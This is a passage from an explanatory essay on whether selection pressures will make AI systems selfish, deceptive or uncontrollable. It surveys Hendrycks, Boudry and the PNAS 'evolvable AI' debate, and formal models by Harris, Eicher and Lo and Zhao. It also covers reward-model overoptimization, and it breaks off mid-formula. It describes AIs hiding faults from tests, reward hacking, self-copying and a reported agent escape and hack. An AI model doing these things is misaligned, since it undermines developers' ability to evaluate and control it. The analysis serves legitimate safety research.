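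Whether this is a catastrophe depends on what happens to the smaller country. Bostrom doubts that its neighbour would leave it in peace forever, and even if it did, he would count the lost share as a disaster because the resources could have supported more good lives. But the example works only if protecting a good life keeps reducing growth for centuries, and happy, inventive people might produce more. Bostrom also warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent, so even someone who accepts his argument might hesitate to start building one.

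### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that harmful selection was the likely course and had already begun.

1. AI systems differ from one another, later systems inherit features from earlier ones, and people adopt and copy some more than others. They therefore meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.
2. Competition between companies and between armed forces decides which systems persist. Those who hand more decisions to the most effective AIs will beat their more cautious rivals.
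3. Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour. An AI that preserves itself, deceives people and gains power will tend to spread.
4. Future AIs will therefore tend to be selfish, and people will lose control of them.

In lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) puts part of this more cautiously, writing that natural selection "may be a dominant force" in AI development.

Lewontin's conditions are broad enough to cover cars and breakfast cereals, so AIs plausibly meet them too. The conditions don't specify where new variants come from. Engineers redesign each new model and borrow ideas from competitors, rather than copying the old model with a few random errors. In the Price equation, any changes they make between generations belong to the copying term, which can outweigh selection in either direction.

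The claim about selfishness comes from biology, where altruism tends to evolve only towards relatives or those who can return a favour. Hendrycks expects neither condition to hold between humans and AIs that surpass us at everything. But AIs could become helpful because people keep the helpful ones and delete the rest.

### AI as a domesticated species

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. His claim that AIs undergo it requires only Lewontin's minimal conditions, which dog breeding also satisfies, but his claim that it makes them selfish requires blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces. Hendrycks notes in an appendix that biologists attach little theoretical importance to this difference. Boudry and Friederich reply that it matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread.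 For example, many kinds of dog are docile and obedient because breeders kill aggressive animals or keep them from mating.

Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as more or less Darwinian along several scales. In a typical case, offspring closely resemble one or two parents, differ from them by small random changes, and succeed or fail because of their own features. AI development is far from typical. Lines of descent mix as companies copy one another, and a new model may differ from the last by large, planned changes. Most importantly, people choose which models to develop and release. Boudry and Friederich call this *domestication*, meaning that humans control reproduction. A house cat that picks its own mates is only partly domesticated, and an AI that copied itself from computer to computer without permission would have "gone feral".

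Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. An army could breed AIs for lethality while controlling their reproduction completely. Breeders also get unintended results, as when a dormant gene becomes active again and makes a new potato variety poisonous.

The laying hens described earlier are a harder case for Boudry and Friederich. Breeders decided which birds reproduced and did not want aggressive ones, yet deaths from aggression rose when they selected for egg production alone. If companies choose AIs by how well they perform for the customer, harm to everybody else could grow in the same way, even with humans in charge of every copy. Muir bred gentler hens by changing the selection criterion, which fits the view that the outcome depends on what breeders select for. But Hendrycks's argument for an unwelcome result evidently does not depend on selection being blind.

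A clever AI might also work out what its breeders want and hide whatever they would reject. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI with a motive to do this must already be selfish, so the deception can't explain how it became selfish. They are right about motives, but hidden faults can persist without a motive. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate models behave badly in rare circumstances, and tests catch nine of them. Only one of the 91 survivors is bad, so the breeding has worked. But that one passed because its fault is hard to detect, and its descendants' faults may be just as hard to detect. Further tests of the same kind will then do little to reduce their share, which will rise if the fault also improves their scores. Boudry and Friederich see no compelling reason to expect this to continue for many generations without an effective response from the designers. Whether they are right depends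 on how quickly the designers can invent new tests.

### Whether competition makes products less safe

Boudry and Friederich also dispute that competition must favour dangerous products. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear safety standards became stricter over the decades, although early critics of nuclear power predicted that companies racing to build cheap reactors would erode them.

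These examples show that competition can make a technology safer, but they are less reassuring about AI. Airline passengers die in crashes, so they have a strong reason to choose a safe airline, and governments regulate both airlines and reactors closely. A person whose AI deceives or attacks somebody else may lose nothing, and an army may want an AI that does this. Hendrycks wrote that the AIs companies and governments adopt to beat their rivals "will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints". This prediction is most plausible where the deception benefits the buyer and harms someone else.

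Boudry and Friederich accept that the outcome depends on regulation, liability laws and what consumers want. They also acknowledge two differences between AI and their examples. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, whereas a general-purpose AI could do harm in ways that no regulator has listed. And the engineers who build deep learning systems often can't predict or explain what they produce. They answer the second point by noting that people bred animals for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

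### Breeding for milk and breeding for intelligence

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI" in *PNAS*. They distinguish two settings. In a *breeder scenario*, people set the selection criterion and control copying. In an *ecosystem scenario*, AIs reproduce in an open environment without human control, and their fitness depends on how they fare there.

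Software already provides small examples of both the ecosystem and the breeder scenario. In Tierra, a simulation from the early 1990s, simple programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved that exploited other programs, and later programs evolved that exploited the parasites. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a recent system that improves coding agents, which are AI programs that write and correct software. It picks an agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests the result. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that such techniques are "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, disagrees, because an agent's chance of producing offspring depends largely on its scores in coding tests that humans chose. He seems to be right about this system, which is a breeder scenario even though it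 is unusually automated.

The three researchers' most original point is that, in the breeder scenario, each success in breeding AIs may weaken the breeder's control over them. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the press release from Szathmáry's institute, explains that thousands of years of breeding have made farm animals easier to control. Breeding cows to give more milk doesn't make them better at opening gates. AI developers, by contrast, select for cognitive ability, and humans control other species largely because we have more of it. The ability to escape could come along with the abilities developers select for, even though nobody would be selecting for escape itself, as in the genetic hitchhiking described earlier.

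Boudry objects that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only play chess, while the skills that make an AI agent useful, such as writing code and persuading people, could also help it get around restrictions. AIs therefore probably do become better able to escape control as they gain the skills developers want, but they won't necessarily become more inclined to escape. Boudry's argument is stronger on that point, because customers and regulators also want AIs that do as they are told, and companies retrain models that they catch misbehaving.

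An AI would not need to be very intelligent to cause trouble. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals' behaviour without having a brain.

The press release also warns that any imperfect attempt to stop AIs from reproducing will favour those that evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose each purge deletes 99 per cent of ordinary copies but only 90 per cent of a variant that hides better, and the survivors then restore the population. The ratio of the variant to ordinary copies grows tenfold with each purge, so a variant that starts as one copy in a thousand makes up about half of the population after three purges. This can happen only if AIs already copy themselves and pass on their differences. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry therefore want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete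 before AIs reach that stage.

Boudry accepts that feral AIs would be very hard to eliminate. He expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The biological record is less comforting than he suggests, because it omits populations that died out. A host species can also survive terrible losses, as Australia's rabbits did after myxoma.

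Another disagreement concerns AI models that anyone can download and alter. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think selection among these models looks more like ecology than farming, since hobbyists, competitors and criminals all help decide which versions spread. A company may select for docility, and a platform that uses its model may then select for holding people's attention. Boudry replies that all these groups are still breeders. Thousands of farmers produced medieval crop varieties without a central plan, and breeders with different tastes produced many kinds of dog, so AIs are less likely to converge on one dangerous type.

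That is a fair point about the typical AI. But if a single line of self-copying AIs could do great damage, having more independent breeders makes it more likely that one will produce such a line. Breeders can also select for a trait without wanting it, as when users who enjoy flattery encourage sycophancy.

### The exchange of letters

Boudry summarised his criticism in a 2026 letter to *PNAS*. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but thought that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close it was. In July, they answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AIs by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures.

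An AI that passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If it then performs a million tasks a day, it could fail about 300 times a day. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that dog breeders could also judge only by appearance and behaviour. But unlike a fault in one puppy, a fault in an AI can appear in a million identical copies at once.

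Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or did so by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve, but argue that the abilities make the ecosystem scenario possible. The scenario does require copying, but for selection to occur, the copies must also differ in ways that they pass on and that affect how many further copies they leave.

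Boudry thinks talk of AI deception misleads people. A moth with false eyes on its wings deceives birds without knowing it, but we can still say what the deception is for, because moths with better false eyes have left more offspring. He sees nothing comparable in a language model that makes a false statement, since its future copies do not depend on whether anyone believes the statement. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters and training procedures, not on whole systems trying to survive.

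This is a good reason not to infer a survival instinct from a lie, but selection can still favour deception. Training adjusts a model's parameters according to how well its behaviour scores, so a deceptive habit that earns high scores will become more common, whether or not the model has interests of its own.

Boudry adds that present AI systems want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them, and would sit idle forever if nobody prompted them. Commenters on his essay brought up an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to one, an agent system driven by OpenAI models broke out of an isolated environment and hacked the company without human intervention. The incident makes it easier to see how AIs might go feral, though escaping an enclosure is not the same as evolving.

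The two sides also disagree about how to act when experts are uncertain. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, and argue that if some experts think society could collapse, governments should act on the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion. Boudry replies that too much caution also does harm, and gives the example of fear of nuclear power, which prolonged the burning of coal and other fossil fuels. But he accepts that a risk of irreversible catastrophe might justify an exception. The reply to his letter relies heavily on an intuition its authors share with Hendrycks. This intuition is a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence about timing.

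### Whether the winners would deserve to win

Some people expect AI to displace humanity and do not regard this as a loss. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, has argued in talks and interviews since 2023 that we should prepare for this succession instead of fearing it. He considers it inevitable because he believes that no authority can make all of humanity act together, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will in time gain resources and power. He suggests that we could think of AIs as our offspring and take pride in them. He also sees a great advance in the change from living things, which reproduce without understanding how they work, to things that intelligent beings design.

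The effective accelerationists, a movement that began online in 2022, appeal to physics. They describe life and intelligence as processes that capture and use energy on an ever larger scale, and they want to help this tendency along. In their founding statements, they profess no special loyalty to biological life.

This view has some merit. Preferring humans merely because they are human can look like prejudice, and Bostrom also denies that it matters whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. If our successors lived richer lives and had wiser judgement than we do, their replacing us might resemble one generation succeeding another.

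Those reasons, however, concern what the successors would be like, so they would apply equally to wise and happy AIs that lost. Anyone who argues that the winners deserve to win simply because they won has assumed that success in competition is good, which is the point in dispute. Moore accused Spencer of the same mistake. Bostrom imagines a plague that kills every mammal, which would show that the germ was fitter but not that its success was good. Sutton's belief that succession is inevitable doesn't show that it would be good, because an inevitable event can be bad. If several kinds of successor were possible, some conscious and some not, we would still have a reason to prefer some to others.

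### Who controls the copying

Boudry and his critics in *PNAS* agree that if AIs copied themselves freely and competed for resources over many generations, the survivors would probably resist human control. They also agree that if people decide which AIs to copy, the result depends on what those people select for. Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. Bostrom reasons similarly when he proposes using taxes and laws to change which variants leave the most copies.

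The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2025) objects to the whole comparison, arguing in *Engineering and Responsibility* that engineers are responsible for what they build in a way that nobody is responsible for true evolution. Her objection applies most strongly to people who describe AI as if it were evolving by itself. It applies much less to the idea of domestication, because a breeder who keeps choosing vicious dogs is responsible for the puppies they produce.

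Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios useful, but doubt that governments can tell which one a particular system belongs to without measurable thresholds. They propose that risk assessments cover the whole system in which a model operates, as well as the model itself. An inspector would then have to find out who can start or delete a copy, whether altered copies can make further copies, and which test score or market determines whether one version replaces another.

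## Models of evolving AI populations

Tyler Cowen replied to Hendrycks's 2023 argument by asking for a formal model. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, published on Marginal Revolution, he wrote that biology and economics have many models of competition, and that someone who puts the chance of doom above 80 per cent should be able to show one.

Cowen wanted any such model to include two assumptions. The first was that people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, so AIs will evolve to please us, at least for a while. He doubted that most people want a ruthless assistant any more than a ruthless employee. The second was that people can give AIs contracts that pay by results, as owners do with managers. An AI that didn't mind risk might then do everything its employer wanted, while one that disliked risk would shirk somewhat. If AIs shirked altogether, people would stop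 investing in them, which is also a kind of selection.

Three models from 2026 provide part of what he asked for. Each is a deduction of what would happen if AIs varied and multiplied in a specified way, not evidence that real AIs do so.

### Parasites in Tierra

Tierra, a much older precedent, was a simulated computer whose memory held 60,000 instructions (Ray 1991, *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*). Its programs really did multiply, although they were far too simple to count as AI. Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, put in a single program of 80 instructions that did nothing but copy itself. Random errors altered some copies. When the memory was full, the system deleted old or faulty programs.

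Most evolutionary simulations score each individual by a rule the programmer chose, then copy the best. Ray set no such rule in Tierra, so a program's fitness was the number of copies it made of itself, which makes Tierra an ecosystem scenario.

The parasites that evolved there were programs of about 45 instructions that had lost their copying code and used a neighbour's instead. No program could write in another's memory, but a jump instruction searched the surrounding memory for a matching pattern, and the program continued running from that point, even if it was inside another program. Copying 45 instructions takes little more than half as long as copying 80, so the parasites could multiply quickly as long as there were enough complete programs to exploit. Some programs evolved resistance to them.

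Ray had not planned the parasites, and they contributed nothing to other programs. But the same process produced a program that could copy itself unaided with 22 instructions, about a quarter of the original length. The subtitle of Messenger's *Digital Darwinism* (1992), an article published by Ray's university, lists "good neighbors" alongside cheaters and freeloaders.

Ray confined Tierra to a simulated computer partly as a precaution. Programs that evolved in the code of real machines might turn into viruses, and would be hard to eradicate because they kept changing. He thought the danger might not be great, since a random change to ordinary machine code nearly always breaks it. Tierra needed a special language of 32 instructions that tolerated random changes better. An AI that writes software does not depend on random changes, so it would not need such a language to produce working successors.

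### A tree of designs

Tierra leaves out the people whose choices Cowen thought so important. Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, includes them in a model where AIs design their own successors and people control the computing resources.

Biological mutations are usually small and roughly reversible, but an AI could design a successor that has little in common with it. Even among programs that would fit in one terabyte of memory, the number of possibilities has about 2.4 trillion digits. Harris therefore models evolution as a branching tree in which no path returns to an earlier design. Each program proposes its successors with fixed probabilities. People can't change these probabilities, but they can decide which proposals to run. A program's fitness is the amount of computing resources people allot to its descendants.

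Long-run success depends on a program's *lineage exponent*, which is the geometric mean, over many generations, of the average fitness of its descendants in each generation. Suppose that program A has a fitness of 3 and all its descendants have 1.5, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have 2. A's line is larger at first, but B's overtakes it by the fifth generation. By the tenth, B's line is 512 times its original size and A's is only 115 times. The lineage exponent is 1.5 for A and 2 for B, so ranking the programs by immediate fitness would put them in the wrong order for long-run success.

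Fitness does not have to rise in this model. If every program proposes exactly one successor, half as fit as its designer, there are no competing successors for selection to act on, so average fitness halves in each generation and approaches zero. The copying term of the Price equation accounts for the entire loss. Fisher's theorem sets that term aside, so it does not rule out this decline. Harris admits that it seems odd for an AI to design inferior successors, but a design that is worse for a while may be a necessary step towards a much better one.

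He restores the tendency to improve with a condition called *η-locking* (η is the Greek letter eta). Every program must have a probability of at least η of proposing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and will only ever propose further copies of itself. In the halving example, let η be 0.1:

1. The first program has a fitness of 1. A tenth of its successors are locked copies with a fitness of 1, and the rest have a fitness of 0.5.
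2. By the second generation, average fitness has fallen to 0.41, because most programs are still on the declining branch.
3. That branch leaves fewer and fewer descendants, while the locked copies of the first program keep their numbers.
4. By the fifth generation, those copies make up 93 per cent of the population, and average fitness is back to 0.96.

Harris proves that if η-locking holds and fitness has an upper limit, average fitness converges on the highest level that any reachable design attains or approaches. If each program only has some chance of a successor at least as fit as itself, average fitness may fluctuate forever. The upper limit is also needed because, without it, new designs can repeatedly arise that are so fit they swamp everything that came before, even if most of their own successors are useless.

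### What maximum fitness leaves open

In Harris's model, programs with the same fitness can differ in how useful they are to people. If the average usefulness at each level of fitness stays within limits and changes smoothly from one level to the next, the expected usefulness of the population settles at the average for programs with maximum fitness. That average will be disappointing if the programs that win the most resources are not the most useful.

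If there is no limit to the harm a program can do, a few harmful programs can make the population harmful on average, even when nearly all programs are close to maximum fitness. Suppose that ordinary programs each do one unit of good and that one program in a million is harmful. If the harmful one does 1,000 units of damage, the average barely changes. If it does 10 billion, the average is about −10,000. As harmful programs become rarer, the effect of any fixed amount of damage on the average eventually becomes negligible, but the effect of unlimited damage may not. In Harris's example, usefulness is the logarithm of fitness, so a program with a fitness of zero has a usefulness of minus infinity and outweighs any amount of good done by the rest.

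Harris also considers AIs that win resources partly by being capable and partly by deceiving their evaluators. He assumes that the two contributions add together and that AIs pass them on independently. Suppose capability contributes 1 or 2 to fitness, deception adds 0.2, and four locked designs start out equally common.

| Design | Fitness | Share at start | Share after 10 generations | Share after 50 generations |
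|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less capable, honest | 1.0 | 25% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Less capable, deceptive | 1.2 | 25% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| More capable, honest | 2.0 | 25% | 27.8% | 0.8% |
| More capable, deceptive | 2.2 | 25% | 72.0% | 99.2% |

Capability spreads faster than deception because it brings in more resources, but deception spreads too. The people allotting the resources gain nothing from the spread of deception, since the honest design is just as capable. Harris's proof generalises this result. Total fitness is at its maximum only when both of its parts are at theirs, so selection that maximises the total also maximises each part.

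The result depends on deceptive AIs gaining more resources than honest ones. If evaluators caught deception often enough to reverse this, selection would favour honesty.

### Would objective tests be safer?

Harris tentatively suggests that people should allocate resources by purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, rather than by human judgement, so that an AI could not gain resources by persuading a judge. He accepts that this would not prevent *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

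This concession matters because the shares in the example above would be exactly the same if the extra 0.2 came from exploiting a fault in an automated scoring program rather than from deception. The proposal replaces one kind of cheating with another. That may still be an improvement, because exploiting a scoring fault does not make an AI good at manipulating people, and some automatic checks, such as those on mathematical proofs, are hard to fool. But an objective score can also leave out something a human judge would notice, as egg counts left out the harm that hens did to one another.

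Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, provides a further check, because models in his simulations are selected for copying by test score alone. Each model is a collection of "beliefs", and each belief is a pair of numbers, a signal (how well it does on the test) and a true value (how much good it does in the world). Each question uses some of a model's beliefs, and the model's score depends on their average signal. High-scoring models are more likely to become parents. True value affects copying only if it is correlated with signal.

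A belief counts as deceptive if it has a positive signal and a negative value. It need not involve any intention to deceive. If signal and value are normally distributed, with a correlation of ρ and averages of zero, the expected share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

This is 25 per cent when ρ is 0, about 10 per cent when it is 0.8, and zero when it is 1.

Eicher ran the simplest version 50 times at each setting. With no correlation between a belief's signal and its true value, the share of deceptive beliefs ended at about 35 per cent on average, because selection favoured beliefs with good signals whatever their value. With a perfect correlation, deceptive beliefs disappeared, and average true value was 0.40, compared with about zero when there was no correlation. Average test scores stayed between 0.39 and 0.43 throughout, so no one could have told the valuable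 populations from the worthless ones by their scores alone. Stronger selection made populations settle sooner, but the share of deceptive beliefs stayed between 19 and 21 per cent.

In later versions, beliefs came from three groups: benign, neutral and deceptive. When the deceptive group supplied only 10 per cent of the initial pool, about 32 per cent of the final beliefs were deceptive. Selection may not account for all of that increase, because the neutral group has an average value of only 0.1 and therefore includes many beliefs with a positive signal and a slightly negative value. Adding mutation, which replaced some inherited beliefs at random, gave selection more variants to choose from and raised the final test score under the strongest selection from 0.70 to 0.96. True value did not rise with the test score. With mutation, it was slightly lower under strong selection (−0.083) than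 under weak selection (−0.058).

Eicher then tried several ways of improving matters. Rewriting the test to target common deceptive beliefs did not help on its own, and true value fell by 0.06. Making signals a steadily better guide to value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores fell too. When he combined both measures with mutation, the share of deceptive beliefs fell by 8.7 points and true value rose by 0.12, while test scores stayed about the same. (The paper's conclusion claims an improvement in scores as well, which its own figures don't support.)

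He did not test the measures in pairs, so we can't tell whether all three are needed. The better signals may have the largest effect, but the simulation assumes they are available. In practice, finding a test that tracks value more closely is the hard part.

### Helping people as insurance

Helping people makes no difference to how well Eicher's models do. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask when helping people would itself increase the number of copies an AI leaves. Their model groups AIs into lineages that run on shared software and infrastructure. In each cycle of training and deployment, an AI either spends some of its resources on a service to people, which Lo and Zhao call *aligned* behaviour, or spends all of them on making copies. An inherited tendency determines how often it provides the service.

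Alignment spreads only if people direct some benefit to the lineages that practise it. When help from AIs makes people richer, the human population may support more AIs, but lineages that never helped share in that support without giving anything up.

Lo and Zhao's main example of such a benefit is repair. A software fault or power failure can stop every AI in a lineage at once, and people may then prefer to restore those that have been helpful. Suppose that such a failure occurs in 2 per cent of cycles, and that people then restore all the helpful AIs and none of the others. In every other cycle, each AI leaves 1.5 copies, or 10 per cent fewer if it helps.

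- A lineage that never helps grows by 50 per cent per cycle, but the first failure destroys it.
- A lineage that always helps grows by 35 per cent in normal cycles and keeps all its members in a failure. Its long-run growth averages 34 per cent.
- A lineage in which each AI helps a fifth of the time grows by 47 per cent in normal cycles and keeps a fifth of its members in a failure. Its long-run growth averages 41 per cent.

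After 100 cycles, the third lineage will typically be about 170 times as large as the second. Like insurance, helping is worthwhile up to a point. The reason is the same as for Brandon's steady and fluctuating organisms.

The share of aligned behaviour that selection favours also depends on how well people aim their help. Let *p* be the chance of a failure per cycle and *c* the cost of helping. Let *s* be the *targeting accuracy*, so that people restore an aligned AI with probability *s* and any other AI with probability 1 − *s*. Finally, let *h* be the lineage's ability to restore its own members, as a fraction of people's ability to do so. If people give no other rewards, the favoured share is

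p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

for any accuracy above one half, with negative results counting as zero and results above one as one. With perfect targeting and no self-restoration, this is simply *p*/*c*, or 20 per cent in the example. Mistakes in targeting reduce it because unhelpful AIs then get free insurance, and self-restoration reduces it because the lineage has other cover.

Selection favours some alignment only if targeting accuracy is above

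[(1 − p)c(1 + h) + p]/[(1 − p)c + 2p]

or, equivalently, if self-restoration is below

(2s − 1)p/[(1 − p)c] − (1 − s)

For alignment to last in the example, people must be more than 85.5 per cent accurate, even if the lineage can't restore itself at all. If they are always right, alignment disappears once the lineage's own capacity reaches about 20 per cent of theirs. If they are right 95 per cent of the time, it disappears at 13 per cent.

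However, selection favours complete alignment if people also reward the AIs they judge helpful in normal times, and the reward multiplied by (2*s* − 1) is at least as large as the output an AI loses by helping. At 90 per cent accuracy, a reward worth 12.5 per cent of an AI's normal output would make up for a loss of 10 per cent. This part of the model is closest to Cowen's expectation that AIs will evolve to please people.

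The insurance result depends heavily on AIs in one lineage acting independently, so that some are helping whenever a failure occurs. But copies of one model might well behave alike in similar situations. If the whole lineage always acted together, with perfect targeting and the same costs, selection would favour alignment only if self-restoration were below about 0.6 per cent of human capacity, compared with 20 per cent when members act independently.

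### How the incentive can disappear

Suppose an AI lineage could become less dependent on people by spending its resources on its own backup systems instead of on being helpful. Lo and Zhao find that selection then eliminates alignment all at once, rather than gradually, as soon as the same resources produce more recovery through backups than through human goodwill.

Alternatively, the number of AIs may outgrow people's capacity to repair them. A lineage's ability to restore itself might at first be only 1 per cent of the help it could get from people. If that help is then divided among 20 times as many AIs, the ratio rises to 20 per cent. In the example, alignment stops being an advantage at roughly this point, even though only the number of AIs has changed.

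People may not keep targeting their help at helpful AIs either. Finding out which AIs have been helpful takes time and money, while people who never check may benefit just as much from AIs that behave well. Lo and Zhao model two kinds of people, those who target their help and those who help indiscriminately. If everyone benefits equally, those who target their help always do worse, because only they spend time and money on checking, and they eventually disappear.

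Targeting can survive if those who do it keep some of the benefit, but only if enough people already do it. With the figures above, no alignment evolves until 71 per cent of people target perfectly, or 79 per cent target with 95 per cent accuracy. Below these levels, anyone who starts checking takes on a burden and changes nothing, like a single family that stopped binding its daughters' feet.

This part of the model is hard to apply to actual institutions. People in the model inherit their habits, and a habit spreads or dies out depending on how many children the people who have it produce. A real government could pay for inspectors out of taxes, so that people who don't check AIs still share the cost. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions and collective decisions could change the result.

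### When favoured alignment is too little

Even where selection keeps some alignment going, it settles on the amount that is best for copying AIs. People might need more. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity increases the growth of the human population, that other AI activity reduces it, and that both effects become stronger as AIs become more numerous relative to people. The share of alignment that people need is then

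(H − G/L)/(B + H)

where *B* is the benefit to human growth from aligned activity and *H* is the harm from other activity, both measured per unit of AI influence. *G* is the rate at which the human population would grow without AI, and *L* is the greatest influence that AI can reach.

Suppose that *B* and *H* are both 0.5 per human generation, *G* is 0.1 and *L* is 1. At least 40 per cent of AI activity must then be aligned to keep the human population from shrinking. In the earlier example, a lineage with a self-restoration capacity of 10 per cent would evolve an aligned share of only about 10 per cent, even if people targeted perfectly. At the height of AI influence, the human population would then shrink by about a quarter in each generation.

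If AIs can grow faster than people without any human help, this decline continues until nobody is left. In the model, AIs that rely entirely on people for repair can't drive them to extinction. As the number of people falls, they restore fewer AIs after each failure, so the AI population collapses and human numbers can recover. This dependence can therefore protect people even when it produces little alignment.

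Chance can also decide the outcome. In one set of 1,000 simulations, the ability to repair AIs increased with the number of people. The runs started from the same conditions and differed only in when failures occurred. In 52 per cent of runs, alignment rose far enough within ten human generations to secure human survival. Early failures helped because they slowed the growth of the AI population while the human population grew large enough to make alignment advantageous.

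These predictions of human decline assume that unaligned AI activity harms people. If *H* were zero, people would need no alignment. Lo and Zhao did not derive the harm from any account of what AIs would do to jobs, food or safety, and they describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not quantitative forecasts.

A population may also take a very long time to reach its long-run state. Lo and Zhao simulated what happens to highly aligned AIs after people stop controlling which ones can multiply. With 50 AI cycles in each human generation, the average aligned share was still at least 87 per cent after one human generation, but it eventually fell to between 20 and 48 per cent. The median time to approach that level ranged from 12 to 45 human generations, or at least three centuries. AI companies would presumably have changed their designs many times by then, for reasons the model omits.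 While people still control which AIs multiply, badly aimed penalties can favour AIs that only appear to comply.

### Where the models differ

The table sets out the main assumptions of the three models, with Tierra for comparison.

| | Ray | Harris | Eicher | Lo and Zhao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What multiplies | Short programs | AI designs | Models made up of beliefs | AIs grouped into lineages |
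| What determines fitness | Success at using memory and processing time | Resources that people allot | Test score | Copies made in normal cycles and restored after failures |
| Where new variants come from | Random errors | AIs designing successors | Random changes, in some versions | A given set of inherited tendencies |
| Standard of value | None | Usefulness to people | A fixed value for each belief | Growth of the human population |
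| Whether people adapt | No | No | The test improves in some versions | Yes, in some versions |

Some differences between the models affect what we can conclude from them about safety. Harris's proof requires designs that can preserve themselves exactly, and such designs would also preserve any hidden fault that had helped them win resources. Eicher's best results required mutation, but he combined it with better tests. When the test stayed the same, mutation mainly raised scores. Only Lo and Zhao let the number of humans affect how AIs fare and AIs affect the number of humans, but they do not model how a new kind of behaviour arises.

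Cowen's request for contracts remains largely unmet. To respond to a contract, an AI would have to compare the payments offered and adjust its behaviour to them. In all of these models, behaviour changes only because some AIs leave more copies than others or because successors differ from their predecessors. For the same reason, none of the models represents a clever AI that decides to hide what its breeders would reject.

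## What training, testing and user choice have selected in AI systems

People already select among real AI systems, and researchers have measured some of the results. This selection happens at three points.

- During training, a model writes several answers, a score ranks them, and an update makes answers like the best ones more likely. The variants here are ways of answering, and they compete for a share of the model's output.
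- Before release, a developer compares candidate models and copies one of them to everyone who uses the product.
- After release, people keep using some models and give up others, and developers have a reason to build more of what people keep using.

Training, testing and user choice each have their own selection criterion. A habit that earns high scores in training can still disappear if testers reject the models that have it. If testers and users like the habit, it can reach millions of people within days.

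### Training by predicted preferences

Developers can't ask a person to judge every answer a model writes during training, so they collect a limited number of human judgements about which of two answers is better and train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict such judgements. Training then selects for answers that the reward model scores highly.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as selection by such a score gets stronger. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model instead and treated its "gold" score as the standard of value. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on pairs of answers that the large model had ranked. They then selected answers by proxy score, either through reinforcement learning or by generating *n* answers and keeping the one with the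 highest score.

The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. For the best of *n* answers, the gain in gold score fitted the formula

gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The distance *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model originally wrote. It is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence, which here equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

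For illustration, let α be 1 and β be 0.25. The best of 10 answers then gains 0.83. The gain peaks at 1.00 with about 147 answers and falls to 0.66 with 60,000. It reaches zero with 24 million, so the winning answer is then no better on average than one picked at random. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log *d* in place of *d* inside the brackets.

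The curve follows the same pattern as the earlier example of dogs with ever shorter muzzles. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers that differ from those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length when answers are already too long. Proxy reward models did better when they were larger or had more training data. Those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

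The experiment leaves out one source of error, because its gold standard is also a model. Human raters sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. In earlier research that Gao and colleagues mention, a robot hand learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A reward model trained on human judgements would learn to predict such mistakes, so using it for training could go wrong in ways this experiment can't detect.

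Collecting fresh judgements during training should help, because the reward model can then be updated as the answers it scores change. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model in *k* rounds adds βd log *k* to the gain from reinforcement learning.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far selection can usefully go with a given amount of data. In their model, the gain can't exceed

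σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

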